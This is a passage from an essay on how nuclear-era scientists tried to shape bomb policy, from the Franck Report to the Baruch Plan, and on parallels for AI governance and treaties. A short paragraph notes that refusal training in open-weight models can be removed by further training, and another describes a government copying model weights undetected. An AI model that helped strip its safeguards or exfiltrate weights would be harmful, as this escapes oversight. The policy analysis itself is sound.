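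Even if Roosevelt and Churchill had listened to Bohr, the outcome might not have changed much. Stalin already knew about the project from his spies, so approaching him would have given little away, but he would hardly have taken it as a favour. Bohr's plan also required the Soviet Union to open its factories to foreigners, which would have been out of character for Stalin. The proposal was unlikely to succeed, though trying it would have risked little.

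### Chicago's advice on using the bomb

By the spring of 1945 the urgent question was whether to drop the bomb on Japan. Szilard took a memorandum to James Byrnes, soon to be Secretary of State, who refused to pass it to Truman. On 1 June the Interim Committee, which advised Secretary of War Henry Stimson on atomic policy, recommended using the bomb as soon as possible and without warning, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017). James Franck's group in Chicago finished its report ten days later.

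In *The Franck Report*, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) made one argument for readers who thought international control was possible and another for those who did not. If control was possible, a surprise attack on Japan would wreck it, because other countries would not trust a nation that had secretly built the bomb and suddenly used it. The United States should instead demonstrate the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island. If control was impossible, an arms race would begin with the first explosion, so the United States should delay that explosion while it built up a stockpile, which the scientists expected to take five or six years. Both arguments count against an attack on Japan, but the second also counts against the demonstration that the first recommends.

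Stimson asked the scientists Arthur Compton, Ernest Lawrence, Fermi and Oppenheimer for their view. In *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons*, Compton, Lawrence and colleagues (1945) replied that they could "propose no technical demonstration likely to bring an end to the war". Von Hippel and Yoshida (2016) point out in *Why the United States did not demonstrate the Bomb's power* that Franck's group had wanted a demonstration for the allies, to prepare for arms control. The four scientists instead considered one for the Japanese, to end the war.

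Von Hippel and Yoshida also consider what demonstrating the bomb near Tokyo could have done. A night explosion over Tokyo Bay would have faded to a tenth of its peak brightness in about eight seconds and left no lasting evidence. A bomb over a mountain forest within 50 kilometres of the city would have felled and burned trees across an area three kilometres wide. They think the destroyed forest might have influenced the Japanese government as much as the bombing of two distant cities, but doubt that restraint would have prevented an arms race with Stalin.

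The four scientists endorsed military use of the bomb in a two-page note that also disclaimed any "special competence" in political and military problems. They recommended telling the Soviet Union, France and China about the bomb beforehand and inviting suggestions for cooperation. Stimson's committee agreed to something similar. At the Potsdam conference in July, however, Truman only remarked casually to Stalin that the United States had a powerful new weapon, and Stalin wished him luck with it.

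Szilard tried once more on 17 July, when he and 69 colleagues asked Truman, in *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945), not to use the bomb unless he had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them. Oppenheimer persuaded the physicist Edward Teller not to circulate the petition at Los Alamos. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016), the petition went from Szilard to Compton, then to the Army officer Kenneth Nichols, and then to Groves, who held it until August. Stimson's assistant filed it, and Truman never saw it. Officials later listed the signers as "Important" or "Not Important", with the dates they had left the project.

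At Compton's suggestion, the Chicago laboratory also polled its scientists that July. About two-thirds of the academic staff who were asked took part (Daniels, 1945, *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*).

| Option | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use the bomb in whatever way is militarily most effective | 23 | 15% |
| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
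| Give an experimental demonstration in the United States with Japanese present, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
| Demonstrate the bomb publicly, with no military use | 16 | 11% |
| Keep the bomb as secret as possible and do not use it in this war | 3 | 2% |
| Total | 150 | 100% |

The first three options eventually allow military use, and together they received 131 votes, or 87%. Someone in authority presented this as 87% support for military use, which Atomic Archive's *Unexpected Opposition* calls manipulation. However, 124 voters, or 83%, chose an option that began with a demonstration. The most popular option was also the vaguest, since a "military demonstration in Japan" could mean an explosion over empty ground or an attack on a small city.

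### The fight over the May–Johnson bill

After Hiroshima the scientists could argue in public, and Congress had to decide who would control the technology. The May–Johnson bill of October 1945 would have created a powerful commission of soldiers and civilians and punished breaches of secrecy with up to ten years in prison. Truman, Groves, Bush and Conant supported it. Oppenheimer, Lawrence and Fermi found it acceptable, but many scientists at Chicago and Oak Ridge did not.

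Garisto's history for the American Physical Society describes how the scientists fought the bill. By the end of October, scientists at the four main Manhattan Project sites had agreed to send people to Washington to meet senators three times a week. They founded the Federation of Atomic Scientists, soon renamed the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), which had a small office and one secretary. In Chicago, Eugene Rabinowitch, who had drafted the Franck Report, helped found the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* to reach a wider public. The National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946* lists the scientists' allies, including the League of Women Voters, a federation of trade unions and the Farm Bureau. Truman dropped the bill before the end of November, and in December Senator Brien McMahon introduced a rival bill that put civilians in charge.

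Scientists changed a government's decision more quickly in this episode than in any other. It helped that Congress could give them what they wanted by an ordinary vote, that few legislators knew enough about atomic energy to argue with them, and that nobody had to give up a weapon.

The McMahon Act, which Truman signed on 1 August 1946, gave a civilian Atomic Energy Commission control over both bombs and reactors. The scientists had also wanted open research, but they did not get it. After news of a Soviet spy ring in Canada broke in February 1946, Congress tightened the secrecy clauses until they allowed the death penalty for passing secrets with intent to harm the United States. Under Truman the Commission kept almost all the finished bombs, but from Eisenhower's presidency onward the armed forces took custody of nearly every weapon, according to The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic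 Energy Act of 1946*. Civilian control did not prevent a buildup, and by 1953 the Commission had a stockpile of more than a thousand bombs. The scientists' movement also wanted international control, and Oppenheimer helped to write an American plan for it, but FAS's *President's Message* concedes that the movement fell short of that goal.

### The hydrogen bomb and the Oppenheimer hearing

The 1946 Act gave the Commission a General Advisory Committee of scientists and engineers, chaired by Oppenheimer. After the Soviet test of August 1949, the Commission asked the committee about a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb, then called the "super". A hydrogen bomb uses a fission bomb to ignite fusion in heavy hydrogen. This fuel is cheap, so designers can make the explosion bigger by adding more.

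All eight members present at the General Advisory Committee's meeting opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, although their report gave a concerted effort a better than even chance of success within five years (General Advisory Committee, 1949). Six members, including Oppenheimer and Conant, wanted the United States to renounce the weapon unconditionally because it might become "a weapon of genocide". The other two, Fermi and Isidor Rabi, called it "an evil thing considered in any light" and wanted to invite other countries to join a pledge not to build it. They thought the pledge could work without inspectors, since instruments would probably detect another country's test and the United States could retaliate with its existing atomic bombs. The same report supported other work on nuclear weapons, recommending studies of new plants for fissile material and a greater effort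 on atomic weapons for the battlefield.

The five members of the Atomic Energy Commission split three to two against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, while Teller and Lawrence lobbied for one. On 31 January 1950, Truman met his advisers for about seven minutes. He asked whether the Russians could build the bomb, they said yes, and he ordered the work to go ahead.

The weapons physicist Herbert York later judged that the committee had been basically right. In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, he argued that large fission bombs would have protected the United States even if the Soviet Union had built the hydrogen bomb first. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin would have seen American restraint as a trick or a weakness. Both may be right, since restraint would probably not have stopped the Soviet programme but might still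 have weakened the United States very little.

Four years later the government used this advice against Oppenheimer. In July 1953 he had published an article, reproduced in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Atomic Weapons and American Policy*, arguing that a four-year lead over the Soviet Union would soon be "small comfort". In December the Commission suspended his security clearance. Its chairman was now Lewis Strauss, one of the two commissioners who had favoured the hydrogen bomb. Nichols, the officer who had handed Szilard's petition to Groves, was now the Commission's general manager and sent the letter of charges. Most of the letter's two dozen items concerned Oppenheimer's Communist friends and relatives and the false story he had told security officers about an approach on behalf of Soviet intelligence, but the last was his opposition to the hydrogen bomb.

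A board of three heard the case in April and May 1954. The hearing was officially an inquiry, but the Commission's lawyer, Roger Robb, conducted it like a prosecution. Robb and the board read FBI files that Oppenheimer's lawyers could not see, and the FBI tapped Oppenheimer's conversations with those lawyers. In questioning reproduced in TIME's *The Oppenheimer Case*, Robb made Oppenheimer admit that he had signed a statement that the hydrogen bomb should never be produced. Rabi thought the proceeding unnecessary and told the board that "if you don't want to consult the guy, you don't consult him" (Polenberg 2002, *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*).

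The board found Oppenheimer loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance, partly because of his conduct over the hydrogen bomb. The commissioners upheld the decision four to one on 29 June, a day before his contract ran out. They relied on his character and associations and no longer cited his conduct over the hydrogen bomb.

Many scientists took this as a warning about giving unwelcome advice, but it did not drive them out of government. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, Eisenhower set up a President's Science Advisory Committee, which included Rabi and helped him pursue a test ban. President Nixon abolished the committee in 1973, after some of its members had publicly opposed his plans for missile defence and a supersonic airliner. In December 2022, 55 years after Oppenheimer's death, the US energy secretary, Jennifer Granholm, annulled the 1954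 decision, saying the Commission had broken its own rules.

### Pugwash and the treaties

Scientists without official posts could still talk to one another. In July 1957, 22 of them from ten countries met in Pugwash, Nova Scotia, after an appeal by Einstein and the philosopher Bertrand Russell. The main organiser was Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who had left Los Alamos in 1944 when it became clear that Germany had no bomb. People came to the Pugwash conferences as individuals and spoke off the record. The Soviet members needed their government's permission to travel and reported to it afterwards. This made them less independent than the Americans, but it also meant that what they heard reached officials.

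At a Pugwash meeting in London in September 1962, American and Soviet scientists proposed using sealed, automatic earthquake recorders to detect secret underground nuclear tests. The idea reached the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, within months, and that December he offered President Kennedy three such stations. But the two sides never agreed on inspections, and the 1963 test ban did not need the recorders because it left out underground tests.

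The other claim concerns the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which limited defences against missiles. At a conference in India in January 1964, two American physicists, Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann, argued that such defences would speed up the arms race, because each side would build more missiles to overwhelm them. Most of the Soviet scientists disagreed, because defensive weapons seemed harmless to them. A smaller Soviet–American study group continued the discussion for years, and the political scientist Matthew Evangelista, in *Unarmed Forces* (1999), credits these contacts with helping to change Soviet minds. But the change came slowly, and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, was still arguing for missile defences to President Johnson in June 1967. By 1972 his government also had other reasons to accept limits. Its system around Moscow worked poorly, and the United States had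 begun building one.

Some of the American ideas reached the negotiations through people who took government jobs. *Are you really in a race?*, an essay on expert influence, notes that many members of a Harvard–MIT seminar on arms control around 1960 went into government and later contributed to the 1972 agreements.

### How much power did the scientists have?

Palladium's *Leo Szilard's Failed Quest to Build a Ruling Class* (2021) argues that politicians, generals and bureaucrats took control of nuclear technology and defeated scientists' attempts to shape it. That is a fair description of 1944–45 and 1949, when scientists were asking leaders to hold back a weapon during a war or just after a rival had tested one, the hardest kind of request. The McMahon Act is a clear exception, and the evidence from Pugwash suggests that scientists also had some influence on how governments understood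 arms control. That influence took years to show and depended on leaders who already wanted an agreement.

The scientists also disagreed among themselves. The political scientist Robert Gilpin, whose 1962 book is the subject of FAS's *American Scientists and Nuclear Weapons Policy*, sorted them into three schools. One, descended from the Franck Report, wanted nuclear weapons to be controlled. The other two wanted to contain the Soviet Union, one with a limited arsenal and the other with an unlimited one. A president who disliked one physicist's advice could usually find another distinguished physicist who disagreed with it.

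*Are you really in a race?* suggests that experts had the most influence when they urged governments to hurry. Scientists who feared a German bomb brought nuclear weapons forward by perhaps a decade (the figure is a guess), although Germany had decided against a full programme in 1942. MIRI's study of Szilard found that the Einstein letter of 1939 did not cause the later acceleration, but Szilard did find it easier to interest the government in building the bomb than in holding it back.

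### Letters and resignations in AI

AI researchers do much of their arguing in public. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause training more powerful models for six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, including Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, but no leading company paused. That May the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war but did not commit them to any action.

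The closest AI parallel to the May–Johnson fight was the dispute over SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take safety precautions. Bengio and more than a hundred employees of AI companies supported it. Other prominent researchers, including Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun, opposed it. The governor vetoed the bill but signed a narrower law, SB 53, the next year.

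In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Public attention to the risk surged, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (2026). *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (Digital Market Reports, 2026) reports that David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left the company by early October and called its culture "broken". OpenAI responded that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed. On 8 October Bengio published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026).

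The nuclear record does not settle whether that advice is good. Rotblat's departure did nothing to slow the bomb, though it left him free to spend the next half-century on arms control. Oppenheimer stayed and leaders consulted him, but on questions other people had framed. A safety researcher who leaves an AI company can no longer see its unreleased models and may be replaced by someone less careful. One who stays may help build what they fear, and lends the company credibility.

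### When the dissenters own shares

The Manhattan Project scientists worked for a government in wartime, under the Espionage Act. AI researchers, by contrast, can threaten to leave, because companies compete to hire them. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage. Google let the contract lapse, but the Pentagon continued the work with other companies. Employees can therefore influence their own company more easily than they can stop a government that is able to change suppliers.

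Employees have also used this power to protect a company's leadership. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he returned within five days. Many of the employees were waiting for a share sale that valued the company at about $86 billion. Loyalty to Altman may explain their threat equally well, but the Chicago physicists had no shares to consider when deciding whether to sign a petition.

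Companies can also use shares to discourage criticism from former staff. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. It dropped the demand after journalists exposed it. The next month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for a "right to warn". They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower law protects people who report illegal acts, but many of the dangers that worried them involved nothing illegal.

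SB 53, in force since January 2026, fills part of this gap in California. It protects employees who report a catastrophic danger to the authorities and requires large developers to set up an internal channel for anonymous reports. Its main protections cover people whose job is to assess or manage such risks, so an engineer on another team who notices a danger has a weaker claim to protection.

Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, argue that researchers should do more than warn. They say that diplomats cannot yet define the risks of military AI precisely enough to limit them, and that researchers should lead the technical work. Another difficulty, they say, is that private companies are driving the development of AI, whereas governments drove the development of nuclear weapons. While Bohr had to persuade two men, an AI researcher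 who wants a limit has to persuade governments, several companies and their investors, and each company can reply that its rivals would carry on.

### American and Chinese researchers

The International Dialogues on AI Safety, which began in October 2023, are a deliberate attempt to create something like Pugwash. Participants have included Bengio, the British computer scientist Stuart Russell and Chinese colleagues such as Andrew Yao. In Beijing in March 2024, the participants said that scientific and governmental coordination had helped avert nuclear catastrophe in the Cold War. They proposed red lines for AI, including a ban on systems that copy or improve themselves without human approval.

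In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Unofficial American and Chinese groups had discussed the military use of AI for years, so they may deserve some of the credit, though it is hard to say how much, as with the treaties of 1963 and 1972. Neither president had shown any wish to give that decision to a machine, and they gave up little by agreeing.

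Such contacts can also give away secrets. A report to Stalin, translated by the Wilson Center (1945), shows that Soviet intelligence sent a group to Denmark in November 1945 to get information about the bomb from Bohr, under the pretence of looking for stolen laboratory equipment. AI researchers face a similar problem when a method for testing a model also reveals something about how to train a better one. They also have less access to decision-makers than the Soviet physicists at Pugwash, some of whom advised the government that owned the missiles. Many of the scientists in the AI dialogues are academics, and the companies that train the strongest models can ignore them.

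## International ownership: the Acheson-Lilienthal and Baruch plans

In 1946 the United States proposed handing its atomic plants and, eventually, its bombs to an international body. The idea came from five consultants to the State Department, who spent about seven weeks on it. Oppenheimer was the only physicist among them. The chairman, David Lilienthal, ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government power company, and the other three were executives from Monsanto, General Electric and a telephone company. They worked for a committee under Dean Acheson, the Under Secretary of State, so their work became known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

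### Why inspectors would not be enough

The consultants began with the obvious plan, a treaty banning atomic weapons, enforced by inspectors. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) explains why they abandoned it. A plant that enriches uranium or makes plutonium operates in much the same way whether its owner wants electricity or bombs. If countries may own such plants for peaceful use, inspectors must determine what each owner intends to do with the product.

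This would take many inspectors. The report cites an estimate of 300 for a single enrichment plant of the type at Oak Ridge. Inspectors would have to check people as well as meters, and keep track of where scientists and probably students were working. The consultants thought Americans would resent this as much as anyone. They also doubted that good engineers would want a job looking for bad faith. Inspectors who did no research of their own would soon fail to recognise a new kind of plant.

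The consultants' main objection to relying on inspection alone was political. As long as rival countries ran dangerous plants, each would suspect the others of cheating and so have a reason to cheat first. The consultants still wanted inspection, but only after some other measure had greatly reduced the inspectors' job.

### What the Authority would own

That measure was ownership. An Atomic Development Authority, under the United Nations, would have a monopoly on every activity that solved one of the main problems of making a bomb:

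- prospecting for, mining and refining uranium and, to a lesser extent, thorium, which can be turned into bomb material once some uranium is available;
- enriching uranium;
- running reactors that make plutonium, and the plants that extract it;
- research on atomic explosives.

Countries and companies could do the rest under licence. They could use radioactive tracers in medicine, run small research reactors and, eventually, run power stations on fuel leased from the Authority.

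Under the monopoly, a country that opened a uranium mine would be breaking the rules whatever it said the uranium was for. Inspectors would not have to prove its purpose, and other countries would not have to wait for evidence of a bomb. The consultants believed that a secret programme from mine to weapon would be too large to hide. If the Authority suspected a site it had no right to enter, it might ask the International Court to request access.

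The Authority would also have been a very large business. The consultants estimated that every kilowatt from a safe reactor required about another kilowatt from the dangerous reactors that made its fuel, so the Authority, an international monopoly, would have produced about half the world's atomic electricity. They thought this work would attract better staff than a police force could and keep the Authority at the front of the technology. But somebody would have had to decide which country got the power and whose mines stayed shut. The report lists these questions and leaves most of them to later negotiators.

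### Spreading the plants, and the trouble with denaturing

An Authority without an army could not stop a government from seizing a plant on its own soil. The consultants therefore proposed spreading plants and stockpiles among countries, so that no country would gain much by seizing its share. A seizure would openly signal warlike intent, and the other countries could respond by using the plants on their own territory. In effect, this meant building the equivalent of Hanford and Oak Ridge in the Soviet Union. The consultants admitted that, as long as all such plants were in the United States, other countries had to rely on American good intentions or build plants of their own.

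The warning time after a seizure would depend on how quickly the seized material could be made into a bomb. The report suggested that "denaturing" fissile material, by mixing it with another isotope of the same element, might slow this down. The mixture would still work in a reactor but would make a poor explosive, and chemistry alone could not separate the isotopes. The report estimated that a country diverting denatured fuel from one power reactor might need two or three years to make a few weapons.

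The public saw denaturing as a solution. On 9 April 1946, twelve Manhattan Project scientists tried to correct this in a statement published in the State Department's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946). Building plants to remove the denaturant and processing enough material for a significant number of bombs would probably take one to three years. A country that already had such plants would need only months. In some cases denaturing would only make the bomb weaker. Two of the twelve, Oppenheimer and Charles Thomas of Monsanto, had helped write the original report.

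Zaidi and Dafoe say that denaturing is not technically possible. This is about right for plutonium, since a skilled designer can make a bomb from the mixed isotopes in ordinary reactor fuel. But it is too strong for uranium, because most power-reactor fuel needs further enrichment before it can be used in a bomb. How well denaturing uranium works therefore depends on how well enrichment plants are controlled, which is roughly what the twelve scientists said.

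### What Baruch changed

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier who had advised earlier presidents, to present the American plan to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission. Baruch opened his speech on 14 June 1946 by telling the delegates they had to choose "between the quick and the dead", according to Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946). He kept the central idea of the earlier report. Under the plan, a country that merely possessed an enrichment plant would be in clear violation, as the Carnegie Endowment (2005) explains.

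Baruch's additions mostly concerned enforcement. Violators would face "condign punishments", and the five permanent members of the Security Council, including the Soviet Union, could not use their vetoes to block them. According to Time's *International faces to the sun*, the speech was warmly received, but delegates later complained privately that the veto clause was "unrealistic". Zaidi and Dafoe write that Baruch also gave private industry a larger role in mining and refining uranium.

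The veto clause probably gained the United States very little. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that if a great power broke the treaty and seized the plants in its territory, the only real sanction would be the threat of war, which other countries could make with or without a vote. Yet the clause became a central point of dispute because the Soviet Union expected to lose most votes at the United Nations.

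Baruch also wanted the process to begin with a survey of uranium resources. The Soviet Union would have had to reveal secret information early, while the United States kept its bombs until later stages and could leave the process without losing much. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto.

### What Gromyko offered instead

On 19 June the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, presented a counter-proposal, which appears in the United Nations' *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* (1946). Countries would promise not to make, keep or use atomic weapons, and would destroy existing ones within three months. According to the National Library of New Zealand's *Russian views on atomic energy*, they would have six months to pass laws with severe penalties for violations. A committee would then discuss controls.

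| | Acheson-Lilienthal report | Baruch Plan | Gromyko Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plants for fissile material | Authority owns them | Authority owns or manages them | Countries keep them |
| First step | Survey and control of raw materials | Survey of raw materials | Ban on weapons |
| American bombs | Given up at a stage to be negotiated | Given up after controls are working | Destroyed within three months |
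| Response to violations | Other countries act on the warning | Swift punishment, with no veto | National penalties; Security Council action subject to veto |

Gromyko's plan was close to the one the American consultants had rejected in March, but began with even less inspection. According to Papers Past's *Atomic energy control*, Gromyko denied at the end of July that he wanted violators to face only their own courts. He said that the Security Council could impose sanctions, but that Americans greatly exaggerated the value of inspection. Historians cited by Zaidi and Dafoe believe that Moscow proposed the plan mainly as propaganda and never expected Washington to accept it.

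### The vote of December 1946

Most governments on the Commission supported Baruch from the start, and the talks did little to change anyone's position. On 30 December the Commission approved the main principles of the American plan by ten votes to none, according to a US government summary held by the human rights organisation ICAAD. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained. According to Columbia Journalism School's *1946*, Gromyko asked again that morning for an early ban on the weapons, but the 85-page report the Commission adopted made any ban part of a wider treaty on control.

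The vote had no practical effect because a treaty needed Soviet agreement, and abstention at this stage amounted to a veto. The two sides kept exchanging proposals until the Commission stopped work in 1949, the year of the first Soviet test.

### Why the talks failed

The simplest explanation for the Baruch Plan's failure is that Stalin wanted a bomb and no treaty would have stopped him. He sped up the Soviet programme after Hiroshima, and he and his successors strongly resisted Western inspectors on Soviet soil. Documents introduced in the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or desirable. The documents are strong evidence of how the two men saw the offer they received, but weaker evidence of how they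 would have responded to a better one.

Another explanation is the order of steps. If the United States destroyed its bombs first, it could not be sure that the Soviet Union wasn't building some in secret. If the Soviet Union opened its territory first, it would reveal where its industry was to the one country that had bombs and was planning how to attack Soviet cities. Splitting the process into small steps reduces the risk to each side but does not remove it. The plan that American officials took to Moscow in December 1945 allowed one stage to begin before the previous one was complete, but Baruch's version went back to a strict order.

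The Acheson-Lilienthal report had treated the order of the steps as secondary, on the grounds that their timing would affect whether countries accepted the plan but not whether it would work once they had. That is logically correct, but it left the hardest part to the negotiators. Acheson's committee, which included General Groves, stressed in its covering letter that nothing in the plan required the United States to stop making bombs at the start.

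Domestic politics pushed the American terms in the same direction. Truman would not give up the bombs without guarantees about the Soviet Union, and he trusted Baruch to protect American interests. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest several motives for Baruch's changes to the plan, including that he may have acted partly to avoid looking like a "messenger boy" for the people who wrote it. In July, while the Commission was meeting, the US Navy and Army tested two atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. The McMahon Act of 1 August kept secret much of the information an international authority would eventually need.

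Oppenheimer accepted that Soviet refusal was a large part of why the Baruch Plan failed. But he called the plan "a negotiating position, not a basis for agreement" (Summerscales 2026, *The Race to Nonproliferation*), and he thought the United States should have approached Soviet leaders directly at the highest level. Zaidi and Dafoe think that any one of several causes would have been enough to make the plan fail. By their account, both governments were negotiating mainly for propaganda by the middle of 1946.

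More generous American terms would probably not have produced an agreement, but they would probably have shown more clearly whether Stalin was the obstacle. The plan also had a weakness that neither side knew about in 1946. Summerscales notes that by the 1950s people had found so much uranium that controlling every mine was no longer workable. An Authority created in 1946 would soon have had to rely mainly on its control of the plants.

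### Lessons from one case

Zaidi and Dafoe draw nine lessons for powerful technologies in general. The most encouraging is that governments may seriously consider radical ideas when a technology is spectacularly disruptive and ordinary politics seems to have failed. Both conditions held after a world war that ended with two atomic bombings. Even people who cared mainly about national power supported international control. James Byrnes, the Secretary of State, turned to cooperation late in 1945 after finding that the bomb was not helping him in negotiations with the Soviet Union. But such support disappeared quickly. Zaidi and Dafoe also found that policy was mostly improvised, and that attempts at cooperation can weaken a country's technological or diplomatic position.

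They warn against treating the outcome as the main evidence, because the episode is a single case and one large shock might have changed the result. They think more can be learned from how officials formed their beliefs and responded to new information, since the episode contains many examples of that. Their account is much fuller on Washington than on Moscow because historians have had more American material to work with. The record is thinnest on what the Soviet Union would have accepted, which matters for the central question.

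### An international owner for AI

The mildest AI counterpart is a joint laboratory, often called a "CERN for AI" after the European physics laboratory near Geneva. Member countries would pay for computing power that few could afford alone and share the results. But CERN has no monopoly on particle physics, and a joint AI laboratory without a monopoly on AI would be another competitor. It might do useful safety research, but it would not end the rivalry that worried the consultants of 1946.

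In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis made a stronger proposal that includes the monopoly. Their Multinational AGI Consortium would be the only body in the world allowed to develop the most advanced AI, and everyone else would have to stay below a limit on training compute. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people.) The Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI, a campaign group named after the 1946 proposal, wants the United States and China to lead a similarly ambitious treaty. The name is a slightly odd choice, because historians criticise Baruch's changes more than any other part of the American plan.

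The 1946 argument for international ownership applies only partly to AI. A uranium enrichment plant in national hands would have been a violation just by existing, but a large data centre could be legal because the same chips can train a new model or answer questions for the customers of an old one. Inspectors would again have to work out what the owner was doing with a legal facility. To get the benefit that the consultants wanted, the international body would have to own or closely control the big data centres, including those that never train a frontier model.

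Smaller data centres would also matter, because a training run of 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP that takes 100,000 chips five weeks would take 10,000 chips about 50 weeks at the same efficiency. Better algorithms would weaken any fixed limit over time. The consultants expected their line between safe and dangerous work to move, so they wanted the Authority to do research at the frontier. An AI authority with the same duty would have to keep building the systems that many supporters of a monopoly want to delay.

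Spreading the facilities among countries works worse for AI than for plutonium, because a government could copy a model's weights from a data centre on its territory and have the finished product at once, perhaps without anyone noticing. If it seized a reactor, its neighbours would see the seizure, and it would still have to extract plutonium and build a bomb. Keeping the weights in one country avoids this problem but gives the host the advantage the United States had in 1946. Splitting the keys to an encrypted model among several countries might help, provided the model never ran where one of them could copy it.

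Denaturing also has an AI counterpart in the safety training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests. With open weights, this training offers much weaker protection than denaturing, because a user can undo it with a little more training, while removing the denaturant from uranium takes an enrichment plant. An authority could instead keep the weights and let countries use the model over a network. That would be stricter than leasing fuel to a power station, and every member would depend on the authority's servers.

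Countries would find it at least as hard to agree on the order of steps. The country in the lead would not want to stop before it could check on others, and the one behind would not want to open its data centres to a rival that was still ahead. A government that deletes a model also cannot prove that it has no other copy, whereas inspectors can weigh the uranium from a dismantled bomb.

### When companies own the technology

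In 1946 the US government could offer to transfer its atomic plants because it owned them. Companies such as DuPont had built and run them under contract but had no rights to the plutonium. The government kept ownership of all fissile material in the country until Congress allowed private ownership in 1964, so the nuclear power companies of the 1950s had to lease their fuel.

Frontier AI belongs to companies and their investors. In September 2026, Anthropic's leaked share prospectus laid out a path to a valuation of more than $2 trillion, and OpenAI was reportedly seeking money at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). Buying both at those prices would cost roughly a hundred times as much as the Manhattan Project, adjusted for inflation. A government could avoid that cost by banning or licensing large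 training runs instead, but the private owners could then lobby, sue or move some of their work abroad. In the same prospectus, Anthropic warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", the kind of risk that might lead a government to want control.

The US government is also unwilling to put AI under international ownership. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) quotes Michael Kratsios, the head of the US delegation, speaking in February of "the rejection of global governance for the pursuit of real AI sovereignty". The United States, the leading country in both cases, proposed international ownership of nuclear technology in 1946, whatever its motives, and the Soviet Union refused. For AI, the US has ruled out much weaker arrangements.

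### The White House Accord

Washington's main response to a run of AI safety failures was the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general.) Basu reports that companies are to have four levels of checks, including evaluation by outsiders and independent supervision at board level. Trump described the accord as "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". Kanchwala (2026) notes in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* that it creates no legally binding rules, though it mentions possible future laws.

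The Accord could still make a practical difference. If the outside evaluators get real access, they will produce evidence about safety practices that companies could otherwise withhold.

But the companies still own their models and decide what to train. The Accord sets no legal penalty for breaking a promise and does not bind foreign developers. It is weaker than the inspection system that the consultants judged too weak in 1946, because the competing companies continue the dangerous work and agree to supervise themselves. Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility.

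Other American officials would rather copy the Manhattan Project than the plans that followed it. Gibbons criticises this comparison as one of the nuclear analogies misdirecting AI policy, and argues that the US government needs time and space to deal with the threats from advanced AI. A crash programme to build it first would leave less of both. State ownership would remove one obstacle to an international authority, because the government would own what it was asked to hand over, as it did in 1946. But it refused then to give up its bombs until every other country was under control.

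## Deterrence and mutual vulnerability

No international body owned the bomb, so each side came to rely on the other's fear of it. Deterrence means persuading an adversary not to act, either by denial, which makes an attack likely to fail, or by punishment, which makes the attacker suffer afterwards. Nuclear deterrence has relied mainly on punishment, because nobody has built a dependable defence against a large missile attack.

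### Retaliation or preventive war

Bernard Brodie, a strategist at Yale, set out the main idea in *Implications for Military Policy* (1946). A bomb that a country could use without fear of retaliation would encourage aggression, so America's first task was to make sure it could strike back. The military had so far existed mainly to win wars, Brodie wrote, but "from now on its chief purpose must be to avert them" (quoted in Arms Control Wonk, 2012). Brodie also saw that the number of bombs would matter less than before. If 2,000 were enough to wreck a country, its enemy would gain little from having 6,000.

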